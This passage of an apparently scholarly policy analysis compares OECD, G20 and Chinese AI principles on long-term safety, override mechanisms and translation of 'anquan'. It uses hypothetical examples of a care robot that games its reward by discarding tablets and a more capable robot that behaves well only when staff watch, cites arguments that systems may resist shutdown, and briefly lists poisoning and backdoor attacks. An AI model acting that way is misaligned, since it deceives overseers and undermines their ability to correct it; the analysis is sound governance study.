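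In its five-year review of the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) said it treats safety and security together because poor digital security can make connected products such as cars and home appliances unsafe. One OECD principle therefore covers both safety and security, as does the Chinese word anquan.

The review also describes how governments had applied Principle 1.4. Canada requires federal institutions to publish an impact assessment before launching an automated system for administrative decisions. Türkiye was preparing a national inventory of data. The only laws the OECD lists against "unreasonable safety risks" are those on self-driving cars in Austria, Germany, Denmark, Japan, Lithuania and the United Kingdom. These governments were regulating systems with a known task, as they would other machinery or administrative procedures.

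### Duties for people and organisations

Principle 1.2 covers conformity to human values in the social sense. It states that "AI actors" should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy, equality, social justice and internationally recognised labour rights. The OECD defines AI actors as those who play an active role in a system's lifecycle, including the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate it.

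Nearly every duty in the five principles falls on AI actors or on the wider group of "stakeholders". The exception is the opening of Principle 1.4, under which AI systems themselves should be robust, secure and safe. Even there, the standard is that they "function appropriately", with no mention of their goals. Writing rules this way has a practical advantage, because a regulator can question or fine a company without first settling how a machine comes to have goals. But a company can respect human rights in everything it knowingly does and still train a system whose objective it has misjudged.

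The OECD suggests "capacity for human determination" as a safeguard for these values but does not define it. The phrase might mean that a doctor, not a program, makes the final decision on a patient's treatment, or that an operator can stop a machine. The first meaning seems more likely because the phrase follows a list of rights. The OECD gives it only as an example, and safeguards need only be "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art".

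Some version of this qualification appears in four of the five principles. It protects small firms from impossible demands, but it also means that the OECD expects nobody to go beyond what current methods allow. Soares and colleagues had found no satisfactory way to make a system corrigible, so a developer who had no such method in 2019 would still have been consistent with the state of the art.

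### Human-defined objectives and learned ones

The 2019 definition describes an AI system as a machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives".

This definition covers part of the long-term safety agenda. For example, the cleaning robot that covers its camera is pursuing an objective that people defined badly. The definition fits less well when training gives a system an objective that nobody chose. Under a literal reading, a machine that acquired all its objectives this way would not count as an AI system, and the principles would not apply to it.

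On 8 November 2023 the OECD's Council replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD explained the change by citing a scientific consensus that objectives can be either. Objectives are explicit when a developer programs them directly, and implicit when they underlie rules written by people or when the system can learn new objectives. For example, a self-driving system may follow traffic rules without "knowing" that their purpose is to protect lives. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers guide further training.

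The stated reasons for the revision were technical accuracy and consistency with rules then under discussion in the European Union and Japan. The responsible committee approved the draft on 16 October, two weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit, so the new wording did not come from the discussions there.

The revision removed an assumption that had made the technical problem of value alignment hard to state in the OECD's terms. The new definition allows for a system to have objectives that its developers never wrote down, but no principle requires developers to find out what those objectives are.

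### The six questions in 2019 and 2024

The OECD revised the principles on 3 May 2024. The table compares the original and revised texts on the six questions.

| Question | 2019 text | 2024 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name AGI or superintelligence? | No | No |
| Does it treat an AI's objectives as a source of danger? | No; it assumes that people define them | No, though it recognises that they may be implicit |
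| Does it ask that people be able to override or shut down a system? | Not explicitly; "capacity for human determination" is an example of a safeguard | Yes |
| Does it mention catastrophic or irreversible harm? | No | No; it refers to "undue harm" |
| Does it call for research on future risks? | No | No |
| Does it warn against a race? | No | No |

The OECD AI Principles of 2019 come closest to addressing long-term safety in their recommendation on research. Governments should consider "long-term public investment" in research on "challenging technical issues", where "long-term" describes the investment rather than the risks. A government could fund work on corrigibility under this recommendation, but is not asked to. The OECD also recommends international cooperation and says governments should encourage "innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". The Principles do not mention the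 Asilomar signatories' fear that competitors racing to develop AI would cut corners on safety.

The OECD AI Principles say governments should consider providing "a controlled environment in which AI systems can be tested", to help systems move quickly from research into use. The OECD's review gives regulatory sandboxes as examples, in which authorities work with firms to test products that do not fit existing rules. The recommendation is less close to the long-term safety agenda than it sounds, since IEEE's AGI committee had wanted secure environments to contain systems that might be dangerous.

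The 2019 text does mention taking a system out of service. Its definition of the lifecycle says the decision to retire a system "may occur at any point" during operation. This treats retirement as a management decision that operators will always be able to carry out.

The 2024 revision made that ability a requirement in Principle 1.4, which now calls for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Operators could act on undesired behaviour alone, without waiting for an injury. The word "safely" also partly addresses Vlad's objection to IEEE that stopping a system can itself cause an accident.

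The principles still omit part of corrigibility. The OECD does not consider that a system might resist its operators. The new paragraph applies only "as appropriate" and does not identify who should provide the mechanisms, although the 2019 paragraphs on traceability and risk management had named AI actors. The OECD moved those two paragraphs to the principle on accountability because it had concluded that they were relevant to all the principles, not just safety.

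In paragraph 51 of its 2024 review, the OECD proposed adding the mechanisms "in light of discussions on potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems". It described this risk as a key topic at the British summit and at the forthcoming summits in Korea and France. A central concern of the long-term safety agenda had therefore influenced an agreement between governments.

The revised principles do not mention loss of control, and the summary of changes published with them refers only to "safety concerns". The OECD put the new safeguard first when it announced the main revisions, again without mentioning loss of control. Paragraph 51 shows that this specific fear was behind the general wording in 2024. Without a similar explanation from 2019, it would be wrong to assume that "unreasonable safety risk" had the same origin.

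### What governments feared from advanced AI

For the same review, the OECD sent a questionnaire to delegates of its working party on AI governance in December 2023. At the time, 46 countries adhered to the Recommendation. Seventeen respondents answered a question about the top five opportunities from generative AI, but only seven answered the corresponding question about risks. Productivity gains ranked first among the opportunities.

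According to the OECD, most of the seven governments that responded considered disinformation and threats to cybersecurity the main risks, and most also chose bias and discrimination, and risks to safety. "Most" could mean as few as four governments. Three governments added other risks: threats to security, damage to social cohesion, and threats to human rights and democratic processes. The OECD does not mention loss of control in its account of the answers, though it discusses the subject in paragraph 51.

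The form of the question may have contributed to this result, because respondents chose from a ready-made list and the OECD asked about risks to "achieving national and regional goals". A government worried about human survival might not have thought of survival as a regional goal. With so few answers, the survey is at best weak evidence of what governments thought, and it concerns 2023, not 2019.

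Another result is more favourable to the long-term safety agenda. Governments ranked governance and responsible use as the most important policy priorities for advanced AI, followed by a group that included the safety of people and "alignment of AI systems objectives and human values". This phrase is close to value alignment in the technical sense because it refers to the objectives of systems.

Elsewhere in the same review, the OECD uses "values-alignment" in a different sense, to refer to what people do with AI. Its examples are a French framework for facial recognition, Korea's national ethics guidelines and a Dutch requirement that public authorities assess how their algorithms affect fundamental rights. In 2024, after changing its definition to allow for learned objectives, the OECD still used "alignment" in both senses within one document.

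### How China came to endorse a version

China is not a member of the OECD and had not signed its AI Principles by the end of 2023. The countries that signed in May 2019 were the 36 members and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

China accepted the principles through the G20, a group of major economies of which it is a member. Digital economy ministers of the G20 (2019) met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted the principles. All the members took part. The ministers attached a set of "G20 AI Principles" to their joint statement, noting that these were non-binding and drawn from the OECD's text. G20 leaders, including China's, welcomed them at the Osaka summit later that month.

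The G20 (2019) annex repeats the five principles word for word, apart from American spelling. China therefore endorsed the whole of Principle 1.4, including the phrase "unreasonable safety risk" and the duties of traceability and risk management. It also endorsed respect for "human rights and democratic values". In Osaka, OECD secretary-general Angel Gurría told the leaders they were affirming AI that "respects ethical and democratic values", according to LondonLovesBusiness' *OECD supporting G20 policy priorities at Osaka Summit*.

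China probably gave up little by accepting the phrase "democratic values". Neither the OECD nor the G20 defined it, and China's official list of "core socialist values" also includes democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law. Governments with very different political systems could sign the same sentence and keep their own interpretations of it. "Unreasonable safety risk" is less open to interpretation, because engineers and courts have long experience of judging whether a product is reasonably safe.

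The G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments in the second section. "Takes note of" is a diplomatic phrase that does not imply agreement. The recommendations include research funding and international cooperation, the two subjects most useful to anyone working on long-term risks.

The G20 also left out the preamble, the definitions and the OECD's monitoring arrangements. Without the definitions, the annex refers to "AI actors" without specifying who they are, and it omits the assumption that people define a system's objectives. The monitoring arrangements required an OECD committee to report after five years, but no G20 committee had to do so. The OECD report led to the 2024 revision of the Recommendation, which added an explicit requirement that people be able to override or decommission a system. The revision did not change the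 G20 annex, which China endorsed in 2019, so the annex has no such requirement.

In their own statement, the ministers listed the challenges AI may present: changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethical issues, new digital divides and a lack of skills. The list did not include accidents or anything that would apply only to very capable AI.

### Why the text is silent on AGI

The Recommendation gives no reason for leaving out AGI. Governments may have been unable to agree on including it. The text needed the support of dozens of countries, some of which might have found a warning about superintelligence premature or embarrassing. The timetable was also tight. The OECD's expert group, which had more than 50 members, held its last meeting in February 2019, and the responsible committee approved a final draft in mid-March.

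Later events partly fit this explanation. In 2024 the OECD cited loss of control in its review, while governments adopted wording that left it out. The OECD itself has no objection to the term AGI. It now presents a set of indicators as a cautious way to measure progress towards AGI, and Stuart Russell, a leading researcher on long-term safety, has been one of the three co-chairs of its expert group on AI futures. But by then ChatGPT had made advanced AI an ordinary political subject, so these events are weak evidence about the 2019 negotiations.

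The principles may also leave out AGI because no one proposed covering it. In the foreword to *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, a 2019 book that builds on the expert group's discussions, the OECD describes its subject as AI "in the present and near term". If the experts and officials had the same time frame in mind when they wrote the principles, AGI would have been missing from the start. Early drafts are better evidence of this than the final text, because a passage on advanced AI that someone later struck out would support the idea of a compromise.

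The other explanation is that the OECD's general rules already covered AGI, so the OECD did not need to name it. The 2019 definition includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" and sets no upper limit on capability. Risk management has to be continuous, so developers would have to reassess a system as it became more capable. According to the preamble, future applications "may be hard to foresee", and the OECD wanted a standard flexible enough to last. A government that took the risk seriously in 2019 could reasonably have argued that loss of control was an "unreasonable safety risk".

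This is convincing for failures that operators can see. If the care robot throws tablets into a bin, a nurse may notice, and good records will help the company find the faulty reward. It is less convincing for the more capable robot that behaves well whenever staff are present. Its records would show full marks, so a risk manager who relied on them would rate it as safe. The phrase "foreseeable misuse" doesn't cover this case, because it refers to what people might do with a system, not what the system might do to avoid correction.

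The OECD's review supports both sides of this argument. The OECD found merit in "explicitly calling out" the need to be able to retire harmful systems, which suggests that it thought the 2019 text already implied this. But it would probably not have proposed the addition if it had thought traceability and risk management were enough.

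## What the Beijing, national and company principles in China said

The Beijing AI Principles came out three days after governments adopted the OECD's, and they mention both AGI and superintelligence. China's national principles, issued in June 2019, refer only to "more advanced" AI. Statements from Chinese companies and their industry alliance are mostly about products already on sale or close to it. Much of the vocabulary of safe and controllable AI in these documents had already appeared in a plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2017.

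### The State Council's plan of 2017

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 was mainly an industrial strategy. The State Council wanted China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It described AI as a new focus of international competition and hoped to build a "first-mover advantage".

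The State Council made safety a condition of this growth. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) gives the aim as "safe, reliable, and controllable development" in one passage and as "secure and controllable" applications in another. Both "safe" and "secure" translate the Chinese word *anquan*. The risks the State Council lists include changes in employment, violations of privacy, and challenges to law, international relations and social stability.

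The plan used the word anquan broadly. Its section on supervising AI anquan began with national security and the protection of secrets, then covered early warning, cybersecurity, product testing and data abuse. Under the plan, officials were to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, so "long-term" did not refer specifically to very capable AI. The State Council also wanted to use AI to provide security, for instance through systems that "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" to help maintain social stability.

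On ethics, the State Council asked for a code of conduct for people who design AI products, a system for tracing responsibility, and early work on safety rules for self-driving vehicles and service robots. It also wanted international research on "robot alienation". Marxist philosophers use the Chinese term, yihua (异化), for people's own products becoming a power over them. The State Council didn't explain what this would mean for a robot. It may have meant machines that escape control, or something much vaguer.

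### The Beijing AI Principles

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence set out 15 principles: seven on research and development, three on use and five on governance. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the lead drafter. The academy's web page, *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, dates the release to 25 May 2019. Xinhua's report from the following day, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), agrees with that date. TechNode and a reprint in a German data protection journal, the academy's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), give 28 May.

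The academy published its principles in both Chinese and English. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, a set of notes made from the Chinese original, greentfrapp (2019) found "no significant difference" between the two versions apart from some mistranslations. greentfrapp also thought the official English version suggested that the academy was writing for an international audience.

Under the "Control Risks" principle, developers should keep improving the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of their systems. The academy gave three reasons: security for data, safety and security for the system itself, and safety for the environment in which the system operates. The English version distinguishes safety from security, while the Chinese word *anquan* covers both. Data need security against theft, people nearby need safety from the system, and the system needs both because it can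 malfunction or be attacked.

For the care robot that hands out medicine, data security would mean keeping residents' prescriptions private. A safe and secure system would withstand a software fault or an attempted hack, and a robot that was safe for its surroundings would not injure people by driving over their feet. The principle is harder to apply to the robot that tips tablets into a bin to earn its points. That robot arguably fails the requirement to be safe for its surroundings, because it harms residents, but making it more robust and reliable would only make it throw tablets away more consistently. Of the four properties, controllability would help most, because staff could intervene once they noticed the problem. The academy did not define controllability or say who should have control.

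**For Humanity.** Research and development should "conform to human values as well as the overall interests of mankind", and respect privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. This is conformity to human values in the social sense, since the duty falls on researchers and the rest of the principle is about how people use AI, which they should not use against other human beings. In the notes, greentfrapp summarised this passage as "alignment to human ethics and values" and listed "Human-AI alignment" among the document's themes. That was a fair summary in everyday English, but a reader who knew the long-term safety agenda could easily have thought it meant the technical alignment problem.

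Under another principle, "Be Ethical", designers should make systems fairer, easier to audit, and more transparent, explainable and predictable. People would also want most of these qualities in a loan officer or a judge. Predictability matters to the technical problem too, since a system with a badly chosen objective is likely to surprise its designers, but the academy did not connect it to objectives.

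**Harmony and Cooperation.** The academy called for cooperation across disciplines, organisations and regions "so as to avoid malicious AI race". It did not give the Asilomar signatories' reason, which was a fear that competing teams would cut corners on safety. The word "malicious" suggests that the academy objected to the competitors' intentions, though a race can also lead well-meaning teams to neglect safety.

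The word "malicious" may come from translation. Chinese uses jingzheng (竞争) for both a race and ordinary competition, and the Chinese version of the Asilomar principles translates the Future of Life Institute's heading "Race Avoidance" as "avoid jingzheng". A Chinese writer who wants to condemn only harmful competition has to add a word such as "malicious". The endorsers of the Beijing principles had reason to want this distinction, because they included an industry group whose members Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent compete with one another. China's government was also openly seeking a lead over other countries.

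The principle does not express either sense of value alignment very clearly. Its guiding idea is "Optimizing Symbiosis", a relationship in which people and AI benefit each other. In a presentation, Zeng (2020) sorted visions of AI into schools of thought, assigning "Friendly AI" to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, "Beneficial AI/AGI" to the Future of Life Institute and "Human-compatible AI" to Berkeley. Zeng listed the Beijing and national principles under a different heading, "AI for Sustainable Development". Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles, therefore knew of the main institutions behind the long-term safety agenda and did not group the Beijing principles with their work.

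The last of the 15 Beijing AI Principles, "Long-term Planning", is the closest to the safety and value alignment agenda. It encourages continued research on the potential dangers of augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence, and says that "strategic designs" should be considered to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature.

Of the other sets of principles discussed so far, only those of Asilomar and the drafts of Ethically Aligned Design had included such a recommendation. TechNode singled out the acknowledgement of AGI and superintelligence as a reason to think the Beijing text had more substance than the OECD's. The wording is still mild, with research that "should be encouraged" and designs that "should be considered". The academy did not say what the risks were, how serious they might be or why more capable systems would bring them. "Augmented intelligence" usually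 means technology that helps people think, so it is unexpected to find it listed with superintelligence. The State Council's plan had promoted research on "hybrid enhanced intelligence", so the academy may have been listing successive stages of progress in AI, starting with one already under way.

The principle does not state the technical problem of value alignment, but work on it would fit within this research programme, since a superintelligence could hardly be beneficial if it pursued the wrong objective. The academy described the result it wanted but not how to achieve it. Laws, international agreements or a decision not to build superintelligence could also contribute.

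Two more principles limit what developers and governments would have to do in the meantime. Under "Adaptation and Moderation", governance should match AI's state of development, partly to avoid hindering its proper use. A government that followed this closely would wait for a danger to develop before regulating it, which is risky if the danger could develop faster than rules can be written. Under "Use Wisely and Properly", users should be able to make a system "operate according to its design", which assumes that the design is right.

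The academy did ask for "data and service revocation mechanisms" for unexpected circumstances. These would protect users' rights and interests, for example by letting customers withdraw personal data from a company that had misused it, but they would not necessarily let an operator stop a machine.

### The national Governance Principles

An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles on 17 June 2019, after collecting suggestions online and consulting specialists. According to the China Daily report *New principles in place for future AI growth* (Zhang, 2019), the principles were meant to be a framework for scientists and lawmakers. The Chinese original is *新一代人工智能治理原则* (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019). Its subtitle, "develop responsible AI", indicates that the committee emphasised responsible behaviour by the people and organisations developing the technology.

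The first principle, on harmony and friendliness, requires AI development to conform to human values, safeguard social anquan and avoid misuse. Both translations examined below say that development must also respect "human rights", but the Chinese term is quanyi (权益), "rights and interests". The usual Chinese term for human rights in the political sense is renquan (人权). In the second principle, both translations render quanyi as "rights and interests". The English versions therefore make the national principles look closer to the OECD's human rights language than they are in Chinese.

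**Safe and controllable.** The committee begins the fifth principle by asking developers to keep improving the transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability of AI systems. It should gradually become possible to audit, supervise, trace and trust these systems. The committee then asks for close attention to their anquan, for robustness and resistance to interference, and for the ability to assess and manage AI anquan.

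Most of these requirements could apply to a bank's credit-scoring program as well as to a robot. An auditor could find out why the program refused a loan, and the bank could trace the refusal to a faulty record. The committee listed no harms to prevent and set no standard such as the OECD's "unreasonable safety risk". It also conceded, with the word "gradually", that systems already in use might not yet meet the requirements.

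The principle's final requirement closely matches a goal in the State Council's 2017 plan, which called for China to have "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025. DigiChina's version of the fifth principle has "AI security assessment and management capabilities". The plan listed these capabilities, alongside laws and regulations, as something for the country to acquire. The committee did not specify who should have them, but it was probably thinking of regulators and testing bodies as well as companies. "Controllable" would then mean that the industry is supervised as much as that a machine obeys its operator.

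The committee did not require that people be able to take over a system or switch it off. A system that investigators can audit and trace is easier to correct after a mistake, but by then it might already have done damage. Auditing would also do little to expose the care robot that behaves well whenever staff are watching, unless auditors could examine how it chose its actions.

The eighth principle, "agile governance", calls for respecting the laws by which AI develops, finding and resolving risks promptly, and governing products and services throughout their life. Its last sentence, translated literally, calls for continuously researching and anticipating "the potential risks of future more advanced AI", to ensure that AI always develops in a direction beneficial to humanity.

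Without other evidence, "more advanced AI" (更高级人工智能) could mean a modest near-term improvement, such as better speech recognition. The Beijing text, which appeared about three weeks earlier, makes a stronger reading plausible because it also combined continuous research on potential risks with the aim that AI should always be beneficial. The similarity suggests that the committee was covering the same subject in less specific language. The vaguer term would have made the sentence acceptable to officials who thought superintelligence was a fantasy, while still letting researchers who took the idea seriously cite the sentence in support of their work.

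The national text is firmer on research than the Beijing academy's, which only encouraged it. The committee told the parties involved in AI to carry out research and anticipate risks, but didn't specify who should do the research, who should pay for it or what should happen if the findings were alarming. It also expected innovation to continue in the meantime.

Unlike the Beijing text, the national principles do not warn about a race. The committee encouraged "open and orderly competition" in a passage about monopolies over data and platforms. It also called for international dialogue, with "full respect for each country's principles and practices", and hoped for a framework with broad consensus. Such a framework would allow countries to agree on safety standards, but the committee did not present such an agreement as a remedy for competitive pressure.

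### One Chinese text in two English versions

DigiChina, a translation project now at Stanford University, published its translation of the national principles on the day they came out. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) posted another translation, taken from China Daily, on the website of its Institute of Automation. The two differ most where anquan or a related technical term appears.

| Chinese original | DigiChina | Chinese Academy of Sciences |
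|---|---|---|
| 安全可靠可控 (introduction) | "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" | "safety, reliability and controllability" |
| 社会安全 (first principle) | "societal security" | "social security" |
| 安全可控 (title of the fifth principle) | "Secure/safe and controllable" | "Safety and Controllability" |
| 人工智能系统的安全 (fifth principle) | "safety/security of AI systems" | "AI safety at different levels of the systems" |
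| 抗干扰性 (fifth principle) | "tamper-resistance" | "anti-interference performance" |
| 人工智能安全评估 (fifth principle) | "AI security assessment" | "AI safety assessment" |
| 有利于人类 (eighth principle) | "beneficial to society" | "beneficial for human society" |

Anquan appears five times in the Chinese text. DigiChina's translators kept both meanings, safety and security, three times and chose "security" twice. The Chinese Academy of Sciences version uses "safety" four times and "security" once. A search for the exact word "safety" would therefore find it four times in the Academy's version and once in DigiChina's, although both translate the same Chinese sentences.

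The choice also affects how the document reads. "AI safety assessment" sounds like part of the long-term safety agenda, perhaps a test for dangerous behaviour before a system is released, while "AI security assessment" sounds like a check by a cybersecurity office. The Chinese can be read either way, and nothing in it suggests that the committee was using "AI safety" as the name of a research field. The phrase "AI safety at different levels of the systems" also adds the idea of levels, which is not in the original.

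Neither version is consistently better. "Social security" is a poor translation because English readers will think of pensions, whereas the committee meant something closer to public safety and order. "Anti-interference performance" is clumsy, but like the Chinese term, it covers resistance to both accidental disturbance, such as noise on a radio channel, and deliberate disruption. DigiChina's "tamper-resistance" covers only deliberate disruption, which makes the fifth principle seem to be more about attackers than it is.

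Both English translations change the clause on more advanced AI. In the Chinese, AI should develop in a direction that is good for renlei (人类), the human race, which the translations render as "society" or "human society". The original is slightly closer to the agenda's focus on humanity as a whole. But renlei is common in Chinese policy documents and appears in the slogan about a "community of common destiny" that introduces these same principles, so its use here doesn't imply a concern with human extinction.

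### Baidu, Tencent and Megvii

Robin Li presented Baidu's four principles in a speech at a government data conference in Guizhou in May 2018. The first, which Li called the highest principle of AI, was that AI should be anquan kekong, safe and controllable. Li's example was a self-driving car that hackers turn into a weapon. "Secure" would be the better translation here because the danger comes from criminals, but the passengers' safety is also at stake, which shows why a Chinese speaker has little need to separate safety from security.

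Baidu's other three principles were to give people more equal access to technology, help them learn and grow, and bring them more freedom and possibilities. When presenting the second of these, Li said that AI should not surpass or replace people. This is a statement of what AI is for, though it may allude to fears about very capable machines. Li did not discuss how a company might keep control of a system that did surpass people. Baidu was investing heavily in self-driving cars at the time, and all four principles make sense as reassurance about such products.

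In a December 2018 speech, Jason Si of Tencent's research institute proposed that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. The Chinese words are easy to remember because they all begin with ke (可), "able to be". "Available" means that as many people as possible should benefit. "Reliable" covers both accidents and attacks, so it includes product safety and security. "Comprehensible" refers to explanations that users and regulators can follow, and "controllable" means that humans should keep effective control of AI. TechNode called the speech the most comprehensive public discussion of AI principles from China, but said Si had given too little detail to persuade a sceptic.

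Tencent's research institute developed the idea of control in a July 2019 report on technology ethics. In the short term, the institute said, the benefits of AI should clearly exceed its foreseeable risks, and companies should be able to contain those risks. For the long term, it admitted that nobody could say whether AGI and superintelligence were possible, but it recommended precaution so that such systems would serve all of humanity if they ever arrived. Tencent's statement therefore comes closest of the three companies' to the long-term safety agenda, although its recommendation was general and did not identify a technical problem for researchers to solve.

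Megvii, a Beijing company best known for facial recognition, released guidelines for the use of AI in 2019. They have six headings: legitimacy, human supervision, technical reliability and safety, fairness and diversity, accountability and timely correction, and data security and privacy. These fit the company's business, since a face recognition system can identify the wrong person, work badly for some ethnic groups or leak millions of photographs. None of the headings concerns more advanced AI. "Timely correction" means that the company should fix its mistakes. Unlike the similar idea of corrigibility, it doesn't address the possibility that a system might resist correction.

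### What security meant to Chinese engineers

Technical documents from the same companies are more precise about anquan than their principles. Huawei's *AI安全白皮书*, a white paper on AI security, is about protecting the integrity and confidentiality of models and data. It describes four kinds of attack. An attacker can add malicious examples to the training data, alter an input slightly so that the system misjudges it, plant a hidden back door in the model, or steal the model by sending it many queries. An example of the second kind is putting a few stickers on a road sign to make a self-driving car misread it.

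Huawei's defences include countermeasures against known attacks and checks that make models more robust. The company attributed new security weaknesses to the complexity of machine learning and the difficulty of explaining how it works. IEEE's AGI committee had worried about the same difficulty even when there was no attacker.

*人工智能安全框架* (魏, 魏 and colleagues, 2020), an AI security framework from December 2020, has a similar emphasis. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, led the work under the supervision of the industry ministry's cybersecurity bureau, and engineers from Baidu, Tencent and the security company 360 took part. The framework describes technical security measures as an important support for putting ethical principles into practice. For these companies, keeping the promise of "safe and controllable" AI therefore largely meant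 cybersecurity work.

The word anquan could still include the agenda's concerns. In 2017, some Chinese authors were already using it for three kinds of danger: criminals who misuse AI, defective products, and a future superintelligence that might threaten people. The engineers' documents concentrate on attacks, but a principle that mentions only anquan could refer to any of the three.

### The industry alliance's draft pledge

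China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released its draft Joint Pledge on 31 May 2019 and accepted comments until 30 June, according to DigiChina. The Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence was still preparing its own guidelines. Its ethics committee had started work only the year before, under the roboticist Chen Xiaoping, according to Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019).

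The alliance made "secure/safe and controllable" the fifth of its 18 articles and covered it more specifically than any other Chinese text of the period. It said that companies should ensure a system operates safely, reliably and controllably throughout its lifecycle, evaluate its potential risks and make it harder to tamper with. It also said that people should be able to supervise the system and take it over promptly, to avoid "the negative effects of loss of system control".

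"Loss of system control" in the article most naturally refers to cases in which one machine goes wrong and a nearby person can stop it. For example, a driver who grabs the wheel when a self-driving car drifts out of its lane is doing what the article requires. The phrase later took on a much broader meaning. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping calling in 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control" as AI advances at a staggering speed. Nothing in the 2019 draft indicates that the alliance was thinking on that scale.

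The article is still useful for long-term safety because it calls for an ability that people would need in both cases. Its weakness is the assumption that good equipment is enough for people to take over. A capable system that expects to score higher by continuing its task might act to avoid a takeover, as Soares and colleagues had pointed out. A company could fit a takeover button, test it successfully and comply with the pledge without considering this possibility.

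Under Article 1, companies should "prevent artificial intelligence from weakening and replacing humanity's position". The rest of the article is about freedom, dignity and human-centred development, and the alliance did not explain how AI might replace humanity's position, so it is unclear whether this was a warning about superintelligence. Article 4 forbids new dangers only when they come from the abuse of AI, which would not cover an accident in a well-intentioned laboratory.

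In Article 14, the alliance asked signatories to "continually strengthen research on the potential risks of artificial intelligence development". Unlike the Beijing academy and the national committee, it did not tie this research to more advanced systems, so a company could comply by studying data leaks. In a passage on education and retraining in Article 13, the alliance also asked members to "alleviate public concerns" about AI. Companies that both study risks and reassure the public have some incentive to play down what they find.

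### The six questions

The last column of the table combines the statements by Baidu, Tencent and Megvii, including the 2019 report by Tencent's research institute.

| Question | Beijing AI Principles | National principles | Alliance's draft pledge | Company statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name AGI or superintelligence? | Yes, both | No, only "more advanced AI" | No | Tencent only |
| Does it treat an AI's objectives as a source of danger? | No | No | No | No |
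| Does it ask that people be able to override or shut down a system? | No, only for "controllability" | No, only for controllability and supervision | Yes, through prompt takeover | Not explicitly, though Tencent asks for human control and Megvii for human supervision |
| Does it mention catastrophic or irreversible harm? | No | No | No | No |
| Does it call for research on future risks? | Yes | Yes | Unclear; it refers to "potential risks" in general | No, though Tencent recommends precaution |
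| Does it warn against a race? | Yes | No | No | No |

The alliance's draft gets a clear "yes" only on the question about override, which is the only question on which the Asilomar principles fall short. The signatories at Asilomar were thinking about distant systems and left out a basic precaution for existing ones. The alliance represented companies that were putting robots and vehicles among the public, so a way for people to take over was an obvious requirement. The Beijing academy mentioned superintelligence but did not ask for an override, and its research programme would presumably have to supply one.

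No Chinese text treats an AI's objectives as a source of danger, but the alliance came close in Article 6, on transparency, which asked companies to be able to describe accurately both a system's decision-making and "the intent of system developers". An inspector could compare the two descriptions and find that the care robot's developers wanted residents to take their tablets, but the robot had learned to empty cups. The alliance asked for the descriptions so that companies could explain their systems, and did not suggest comparing them.

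## What Chinese researchers said, and what surveys found

None of the Chinese principles treated an AI system's objectives as a source of danger, but scientists speaking for themselves had more freedom than drafting committees. Several discussed strong AI (强人工智能), the term Chinese writers often use for AI that matches or exceeds people, and disagreed about whether anyone should build it. Those who thought it dangerous often attributed the danger to machine consciousness, whereas long-term safety researchers attributed it to badly chosen objectives, which could make a machine dangerous even if it wasn't conscious.

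### A debate in Beijing in 2017

On 21 May 2017, two months before the State Council issued its plan, six researchers debated general AI on a conference stage in Beijing. The events website 活动家 published the transcript as *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017). Huang Tiejun of Peking University, who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, called strong AI the field's ultimate goal. Huang argued that computers had changed the world because they are general machines that can do many jobs with different software. Huang thought companies could reasonably make money from specialised AI, but the discipline should aim for general AI.

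Huang wanted to reach it by copying the brain's neural networks in fine detail. Huang pointed out that an aeroplane can cross an ocean but needs a runway, while a fly with about a hundred thousand neurons can take off anywhere, chase and dodge. Huang expected consciousness to emerge in machines. It would differ from human consciousness, but people could communicate with the machines much as they do with animals.

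Two of the others had practical objections. Chen Baoquan of Shandong University said that too much discussion of strong AI might waste time, because researchers had to master simpler abilities such as pattern recognition first. Yan Shuicheng of the security company 360 wanted industry to concentrate on specialised AI and leave strong AI to universities.

The danger of AI came up near the end, when a student asked where AI would need to be conscious. Zha Hongbin, also of Peking University, linked consciousness to purposes that living things evolved to have, such as surviving and passing on their genes. Machines in practical use need no such purposes, so Zha did not expect engineers to consider consciousness for a long time. Luo Jiebo of the University of Rochester in the United States agreed, adding that AI should not be conscious unless people want it to wipe them out. Liang Jiaen of the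 speech technology company Unisound saw no need to worry yet, since nobody knew how to make a conscious machine.

These were short answers at the end of a session that had overrun, but they show a real difference from the long-term safety agenda. Luo seems to reason that consciousness and the drive to survive go together, so a machine without consciousness has no reason to fight people. But the off-switch calculation by Soares and colleagues includes neither consciousness nor an evolved instinct. If their calculation is right, engineers could follow Luo's advice exactly and still build a machine that resists them.

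### Whether anyone should build strong AI

Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, rejected Huang's goal in a 2018 essay for the China Computer Federation's magazine. Zhou argued that mainstream research was not heading towards strong AI and that existing methods would not turn into it by themselves. He also argued that researchers should not pursue strong AI even if it were possible, because a machine with a mind of its own and superhuman abilities could threaten human survival.

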